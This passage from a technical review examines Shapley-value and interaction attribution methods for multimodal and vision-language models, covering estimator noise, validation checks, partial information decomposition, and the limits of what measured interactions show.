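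ProxySHAP is biased without the correction. It returns exact zeros for pairs that the trees never used together, which can mean either that there is no interaction or that the trees missed it. The correction removes this bias and makes the estimate exact once the sample covers every coalition, but until then it adds sampling noise to every pair. For larger sets or many players, that noise can be worse than the bias. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly below 30 players. Above that, the number of calls should be much larger than n^(k − 1) for interactions up to order k, which meant more than 10,000 for medium-sized games in their tests. On CLIP, the correction didn't improve the estimates.

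On 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, ProxySHAP had the lowest error of the estimators compared, both with small budgets, where ProxySPEX had been best, and with large ones, where KernelSHAP-IQ had been best. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based stand-in, but the advantage also held for neural networks. Tuning the stand-in's settings improved the results considerably.

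Thies and colleagues could compare ProxySHAP's estimates with exact answers only for games with at most 25 players and for larger games with special structure, such as trees. For CLIP, they had to rely on tests of faithfulness, so the evidence that ProxySHAP finds the right interactions between patches and words is indirect.

### Networks trained to predict attributions

All the estimators so far start from scratch for each input. Another approach is to compute attributions for many inputs once and train a network to predict them for new ones. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models. Its method, Seq2SHAP, uses the model's internal state at the middle layer to predict a Shapley value for each question token and each group of image patches. A new input needs two runs of the vision-language model and one of the small network,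 which makes Seq2SHAP 187 times faster than KernelSHAP.

The score in this game measures how close the chatbot's answer probabilities are to those it would give from the text alone, so a token with a positive value pulls the chatbot towards its text-only answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine these values into one measure of language bias per prediction. On a benchmark for such bias, accuracy fell from 96% among the tenth of predictions with the lowest bias to 15% among the tenth with the highest.

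The training targets are noisy KernelSHAP estimates. Their random errors largely average out over many training inputs, but the network learns their systematic errors. Like any trained predictor, it may also fail without warning on inputs unlike its training data. Comparing its outputs with KernelSHAP estimates on a small sample of the new inputs would reveal such failures.

Seq2SHAP predicts one value per player, so it can't separate main effects from interactions. A similar network for pairs seems possible, but training it would require reasonable pair estimates for thousands of inputs, and those estimates take a lot of compute.

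### How noise grows with the order

Some scores vary between runs for the same coalition, because the chatbot samples its answers or the replacement for an absent player is random. If each score has an independent error of size s, a Möbius coefficient of k players has an error of 2^(k/2) · s, as in the earlier three-modality example. Reducing that error to s requires computing each of the 2^k scores in the coefficient 2^k times, for a total of 4^k runs.

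| Players in the set | Scores combined | Error | Runs for an error of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4s | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2s | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8s | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4s | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 8s | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32s | 1,048,576 |

Suppose a chatbot answers Yes about half the time and the score is the share of Yes among 25 sampled answers. Then s is 0.1, and the error is 0.2 for a pair and 0.8 for a set of six. A six-way interaction would have to be larger than the whole range of the score to stand out clearly from the error.

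This noise has less effect on indices that average over contexts. With m random coalitions, it gives the Banzhaf interaction of k players an error of about 2^k · s / √m. For m = 10,000, that is 0.04s for a pair and 0.64s for a set of six, compared with 2s and 8s for the Möbius coefficients. Sampling only some of the coalitions adds further error.

Using the same replacement images and notes for every score in a discrete derivative usually also reduces the derivative's error, because the scores then share much of their error and the shared part cancels in the subtraction. Even when the scores are exact, the many small coefficients that sparse methods leave out act as noise.

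### Checking an estimate

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ's estimates of STII and aggregated SII add up to the correct total for any sample, and Seq2SHAP shifts its predictions so that they do too. In both cases the individual terms can still be badly wrong, so a correct total is little evidence of accuracy.

The simplest useful check is to repeat the estimate with new random seeds, redrawing the coalitions and, where relevant, the replacements and answers. Terms that change sign or drop out of the top ten are not worth interpreting. Agreement between runs rules out large random errors but not bias, since an uncorrected tree model may miss the same interaction every time. Doubling the budget helps reveal bias, because a biased estimate often drifts as the stand-in model improves.

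The runs also give a standard error for each term, and SHAP-IQ gives one from a single run. But with 25,425 pairs, ordinary 95% intervals would exclude zero for about 1,270 of them even if the model had no interactions. To keep the chance of any false discovery near 5%, a pair's estimate has to be about 4.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.

Reports should also state which uncertainty an interval covers. The intervals in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* describe how a modality's Shapley value varies among similar inputs. The method computes each value from every subset of modalities, so the intervals don't measure the error from sampling coalitions.

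For regression, sparse and tree-based methods, the best general test is still R² on coalitions that were not used in the fit. Butler and colleagues use 1,000 such coalitions per input. If R² is high on the fitted coalitions but low on new ones, the explanation has overfit. A high R² on new coalitions supports the explanation as a whole but hardly tests the interaction between any particular pair. For example, if scores vary across random coalitions with a standard deviation of 0.2, leaving out a Banzhaf interaction of 0.05 lowers the best possible R² by only 0.004.

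A pair that matters for a decision should therefore be tested separately. The test samples 100 new contexts using the chosen index's weights, runs the model in each context with neither player, each player alone, and both, and averages the resulting discrete derivatives. This takes 400 model calls and doesn't assume sparsity or hierarchy. If the derivatives have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across contexts, the standard error is 0.02. The contexts have to be new because the strongest pairs in a long list rank highly partly by chance, so their original estimates tend to be too large.

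## What a measured interaction does and does not show

An interaction estimate that passes every check on sampling error can still mislead people who infer more from it than the coalition scores support. For example, a hospital might take a large image–text interaction as proof that its records hold complementary information, or as a description of how the network reasons, but both conclusions need a different kind of evidence.

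### Synergy in the data

Partial information decomposition (PID) defines synergy as a property of data. It starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much two inputs X₁ and X₂ together reduce uncertainty about a label Y, and splits it into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either input provides. U₁ is unique to the first input, U₂ is unique to the second, and S is synergy, which requires both. Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for these four unknowns. The total is R + U₁ + U₂ + S, the first input alone gives R + U₁, and the second alone gives R + U₂.

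*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of synergy from Bertschinger and colleagues. The definition compares the real data with every dataset in which each input, taken separately, has the same relationship to the label but the two inputs may be paired differently. Synergy is the total information the two inputs together provide about the label in the real data, minus the smallest total among these datasets. The reasoning is that redundant and unique information should depend only on how each input separately relates to the label, so any information that re-pairing can remove must be synergy.

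In the XOR rule from the InterSHAP tests, each input alone is unrelated to the label. Re-pairing the inputs can therefore leave them with no information about the label, even together, so the full 1 bit of information is synergy. For a logical AND, each input alone provides 0.31 of the label's 0.81 bits. Re-pairing the inputs so that they are always equal means the second adds nothing to the first's 0.31 bits, so the other 0.50 is synergy.

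The same argument gives the values for a sum of two bits. The last column shows the model's interaction at the input (1, 1), computed by averaging over the values of absent bits. The score is the probability of the correct answer, except in the fourth row, where it is the sum itself.

| Output | Redundant | Unique | Synergy | Model interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
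| AND | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| OR | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Sum of two bits | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both measures show that XOR needs both inputs. They differ on the sum, which is purely additive and so has no interaction, but has as much synergy as XOR because determining the total takes both bits. AND and OR have opposite-signed interactions at (1, 1), but their PID values are identical because OR is AND with 0 and 1 swapped in the inputs and output, and renaming values doesn't change information.

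Liang and colleagues tested a similar case, with two classes drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The best classifier here has a straight-line boundary and additive log-odds. They still found synergy, which was highest when the line between the cloud centres ran diagonally. Switching from Cartesian to polar coordinates changed every part of the decomposition but not the total.

Duplicated inputs show the gap from the other side. Suppose image and text always contain the same bit and the label equals that bit. The data then have one redundant bit and no synergy. The four models below are all perfect on these data. The table gives their scores when the bit is 1 and an absent input counts as 0:

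| Model | Image only | Text only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averages the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Requires both | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Accepts either | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The data don't determine which of these a network will learn, so a model can have a strong positive interaction on a task with no synergy. The reverse, a weak interaction on a task with high synergy, seems to happen in practice. Liang and colleagues estimate that half the information in UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, is synergy, but the models Wen and colleagues trained on it had InterSHAP scores of 6–7%.

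PID estimates on real data are also rough. On synthetic data whose labels depended only on synergy, with a true value of about 0.56 bits, Liang and colleagues' two estimators gave 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, plus some redundancy that wasn't there. The estimators ranked the parts correctly, and Liang and colleagues recommend using the values only for such comparisons. For photographs and questions in the VQA 2.0 benchmark, estimated synergy was 75% of the total.

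### PID applied to models

PID can describe a model if the model's predictions replace the labels. Liang and colleagues did this for ten ways of fusing two inputs. On datasets that each contained only one kind of information, the models captured on average 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 bits of unique information and 0.21 bits of synergy. Additive fusion captured 0.09 bits of synergy and a network that multiplies its inputs captured 0.33, so the measure tracks the ability to combine inputs, though imperfectly.

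They also compared these values with the loss of accuracy when an input was missing. Accuracy fell more when the missing input had more unique information (a correlation of 0.8). When unique information was close to zero, the loss correlated with synergy instead (0.73). This fits the fact that deleting an input removes both its main effect and its interaction.

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) applies PID inside vision–language models. The researchers group the text, image and output embeddings into clusters, estimate the four parts, and report each modality's share of the unique information. Across four models and several benchmarks, text's share ranged from 49% to 65%.

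This share leaves out redundancy and synergy, so it can't show whether a model combines its inputs. In the validation test, two independent inputs with the same distribution each received about 50%, whether the output was their sum or their product. The exact unique information is zero in both cases, because each input relates to the output in the same way, and their values can be re-paired to make the inputs identical without changing that relationship. The true share is therefore 0/0, which is undefined, so the 50% must come from clustering and other estimation error.

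DMIL, a training method from *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, uses a network with separate components for redundant, unique and synergistic information. The synergistic component includes the product of the two inputs' features. On UR-FUNNY, DMIL reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for ordinary joint training and 62.6% for an ensemble of single-modality models. This gain supports using the design for training, but it doesn't establish that the component labelled synergistic contains only synergy.

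### What a negative interaction can mean

A negative interaction does not necessarily mean that the inputs conflict, because the sign depends on which class the score refers to. The pneumonia patient from the first section had an interaction of +0.30. If the score is instead the probability of *no* pneumonia, the four values become 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10, and the interaction is −0.30. What the sign means also depends on the signs of the main effects. If a clear radiograph and a reassuring note each lower the log-odds by 2, and both together also lower them by 2, the interaction is +2, even though the inputs only repeat each other.

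When both main effects are positive, a negative interaction has at least three possible explanations. In this table the log-odds start at 0:

| Case | Image only | Text only | Both | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated score | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Repeated evidence | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | −1.8 | −0.36 |
| Inputs that cancel | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −0.76 |
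| Opposing evidence | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what most people mean by conflict. The image raises the model's score for the disease and the note lowers it, so their main effects have opposite signs. There is no interaction because the model adds the two effects.

Comparing the direction of each input's effect with and without the other input is a useful first check. If neither direction changes, some increasing rescaling of the four scores will remove the interaction entirely. For example, the pneumonia scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90 could be relabelled 0, 2, 3 and 5, so that the separate effects of 2 and 3 add up to the joint effect of 5. If an input's effect reverses, no increasing rescaling can remove the interaction, so a saturated score can't explain it.

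*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of an input whose effect changes sign. A decision tree estimates the probability that an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. A light reading of 320 raises the probability from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is missing, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known to be 10. These effects are +0.16 and −0.24, so the interaction is −0.40. The Shapley value of light is the average of the two effects, only −0.04, so a reader would mistake an important input for an unimportant one.

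Reversals aside, telling saturation from repetition requires choosing the scale before looking at the result, or at least using one scale for many inputs. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) learns the scale by searching for an increasing transformation under which the players' contributions add up across all coalitions, while limiting how many players have a nonzero contribution. A good additive fit after such rescaling doesn't rule out redundancy. For example, a payoff equal to the largest single contribution is a textbook case of redundancy, yet it becomes nearly additive when the scores are raised to a high power. With a tenth power, adding two contributions of 1 on the transformed scale and converting back gives 1.07, close to the true payoff of 1.

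Log-odds are a better-justified scale for measuring interactions than a learned one. If the radiograph and the note are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, their contributions to the correct log-odds add, by Bayes' rule. If the note only repeats the radiograph, the correct log-odds are the same with both as with either one. A well-calibrated model should therefore have an interaction near zero for independent evidence and a negative one for repeated evidence, provided that it falls back on the right base rate when an input is missing. To test whether repetition caused a negative interaction, one can replace the note with one that supports the same diagnosis on other grounds, such as a blood test. If it did, the interaction should shrink toward zero.

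### The same scores from different mechanisms

A network that scores 1 with both inputs and 0 otherwise could be multiplying an image signal by a text signal, or adding the two and applying a threshold, as in an earlier example. It could also have memorised this patient. The interaction is 1 in all three cases. Every index in the preceding sections is computed from the coalition scores, so none of them can distinguish mechanisms that give the same scores.

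The scores also don't determine how the model behaves between the points where it was run. Suppose a model has one input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. In one version, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input increases. In another, it rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. The input's score is +1 in both versions, but increasing the input slightly further raises the first version's output and lowers the second's.

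Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result. It covers attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP (a family of Shapley-value methods) and the gradient-based Integrated Gradients both have. One is efficiency, and the other is that in a purely additive model each feature gets what it would get alone. Someone uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in a feature, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem states that in the worst case

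specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct decisions when the first or the second description is true. A coin toss achieves the same.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the reference puts some weight outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any chosen behaviour near the input and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and their local behaviour can be inferred from the attribution. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, the proof constructs a model that has both.

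A worst case could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

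The theorem covers only feature attributions, but the reason behind it also applies to interaction indices. With a fixed reference, even a full Möbius decomposition uses the model's output at only 2^n points, so it can't show how the output would change if a patch were slightly darker.

Defenders can answer that the attribution was never meant to describe small changes. Sarpong and Commey restate the uniqueness theorem, but add that it does not determine which game to use. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism and reply that attribution methods remain crucial for analysing large vision models, an argument from usefulness that does not address the theorem. The critics' position is fairly close to the defenders'. Kumar and the same co-authors had argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the game doesn't match the uses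 people propose for it, and advised against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the task and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, if the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

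Removing a whole modality is one setting where the game matches the question. In the pneumonia example, replacing this radiograph with the chosen stand-in lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40 when the note is present, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when it is absent. These are causal effects on the model's output, whatever the mechanism. In general, the decomposition describes exactly how the score responds to a stated set of removals. A claim about the patient's disease, or about a different edit to the radiograph, needs a separate experiment.

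### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues measure how much a single Shapley value leaves out. They represent each coalition as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two coalitions that differ by one player. For a given player, they assign its marginal contributions to the edges where it joins a coalition and zero to all other edges. They then find the corner values whose differences along the edges come closest to these numbers. The player's Shapley residual is the part that the differences can't match.

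For the pneumonia patient, the cube is a square. The image contributes 0.20 on one edge and 0.50 on the opposite one. The best fit is off by 0.075 on each of the four edges, so the residual has length √(4 · 0.075²) = 0.15. The fitted value at the full coalition is 0.35, the image's Shapley value. The text's residual has the same length. With two players, the residual's length is always half the absolute interaction, so it adds no information to the interaction and omits its sign.

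The residual is more useful as a warning next to a list of Shapley values. If the game is not additive, at least one residual is nonzero. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent inputs averaging 0, every Shapley value is 1 in both models, even though the second model's output rises twice as fast with x₂ as with x₁. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ are nonzero only in the second model.

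Their invented admissions rule, a starker case, scores applicants as g + d − 2gd, where gender g and department d are each coded as 1 or −1. For an applicant with both equal to 1, each main effect is +1 and the interaction is −2, so both Shapley values are 0. An auditor who saw only those zeros would wrongly conclude that the rule does not use gender.

Computing residuals exactly requires the full table of scores, which limits it to 20 or 30 players. With conditional replacement, residuals also reflect correlation in the data. For example, for the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ with a correlation of α, both residuals are 2α.

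### Importance to a model and importance to the task

A modality's importance to a model may change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking of them can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair. For two such features, retraining with a new random seed reverses their order half the time. In gradient-boosted trees, the feature that the first tree happens to use can have 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, which is 5.3 times at a correlation ρ of 0.9.

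Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it meant reporting ties. They say these results are not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

Those results concern tabular features, but the same problem could easily arise with a radiograph and the report written from it. One training run may produce a model that relies on the image, and the next a model that relies on the text. Finding that one model used the image therefore doesn't show that the image is what matters for the task. To support a claim about the task, the analysis should cover several retrained models.

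### Does the image modify the text?

The discrete derivative of a pair is the same whichever player comes first, so the indices don't show a direction. They therefore don't support the common description of an interaction as one input changing the meaning of the other.

The meta-attributions that Baniecki and colleagues proposed in May 2026 are meant to give interactions a direction. As in the earlier video example, they measure how much one player's presence changes another's attribution, and they work with any attribution method. With Shapley values the effects in the two directions are equal by design, so only methods that use gradients or the network's internals can show a direction.

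Their example is the function x₁ + x₁x₂². Multiplying each input by its gradient, a common attribution method, gives x₁ an attribution of x₁ + x₁x₂² and x₂ an attribution of 2x₁x₂². At (1, 1), including x₂ therefore adds 1 to the attribution of x₁, while including x₁ adds 2 to the attribution of x₂.

That asymmetry comes from the square and depends on how the input is written. If the model receives z = x₂² instead of x₂, the function becomes x₁ + x₁z and both influences are 1, even though the model's outputs and all the coalition scores are unchanged. The direction therefore describes how an attribution method responds in a particular choice of coordinates, and it should not be read as the order in which the network processes its inputs.

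An asymmetric interaction measure can be informative about a transformer. Baniecki and colleagues applied such a measure to AttnLRP, which traces a language model's output back through its layers, using a prompt about classifying chest scans. In Gemma 3, the presence of "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the attribution of "embolism". A symmetric index would merge these two effects into one number, where they could partly cancel.

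For image–text models, meta-attribution was applied only to the influence of caption words on image patches. In the pointing game with four objects named, it raised the score of the Grad-ECLIP heatmap on a CLIP model from 0.25 to 0.84, compared with 0.79 for FIxLIP and 0.86 for exCLIP. Much of that increase comes from using one map per word instead of one for the whole caption. The result is good evidence that meta-attributions can match words to regions, but it doesn't test the direction of influence. Showing that the image changes how the network represents the text would require intervening on the network's internal representations of the text.

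### Whether people understand the numbers

Even an exact decomposition does little for a clinician who misreads it. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found misconceptions among data scientists about what Shapley values represent and how they can be used. Kumar and colleagues expect their own residuals to be hard to interpret too, and call for tests with users before anyone relies on them. Baniecki and colleagues also concede that second-order explanations take more mental effort to understand.

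The human studies by Liang and colleagues test whether people can recognise interactions in the data. Three annotators saw both modalities and the label, and rated redundancy, uniqueness and synergy from 0 to 5. All had or were working towards a graduate degree in a technical field and knew machine learning. Their agreement looked good overall, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) between 0.68 and 0.72.

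Within the humour and sarcasm datasets, however, agreement on synergy and on information unique to the language was slightly below zero. Annotators couldn't agree whether a joke was in the words alone or in the words together with the delivery. Differences between datasets probably explain much of the good overall agreement, since a question about a photograph obviously requires the photograph. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) uses the same kind of rating and also derives PID values from partial or counterfactual labels.

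If graduate-level annotators disagree about where the interaction lies even with the joke in front of them, it seems unsafe to assume that users will interpret an interaction term correctly without training. A simple experiment could test this directly. One group of clinicians would see the Shapley values for the four invented models in the first section, and another would see the main effects and interactions. Both groups would predict the score each model gives without the image. These scores range from 0.20 to 0.70, but the models have identical Shapley values, so the first group could not tell them apart. The second group would only need to add the text's main effect to the starting score of 0.10, and the experiment would show how many of them do.
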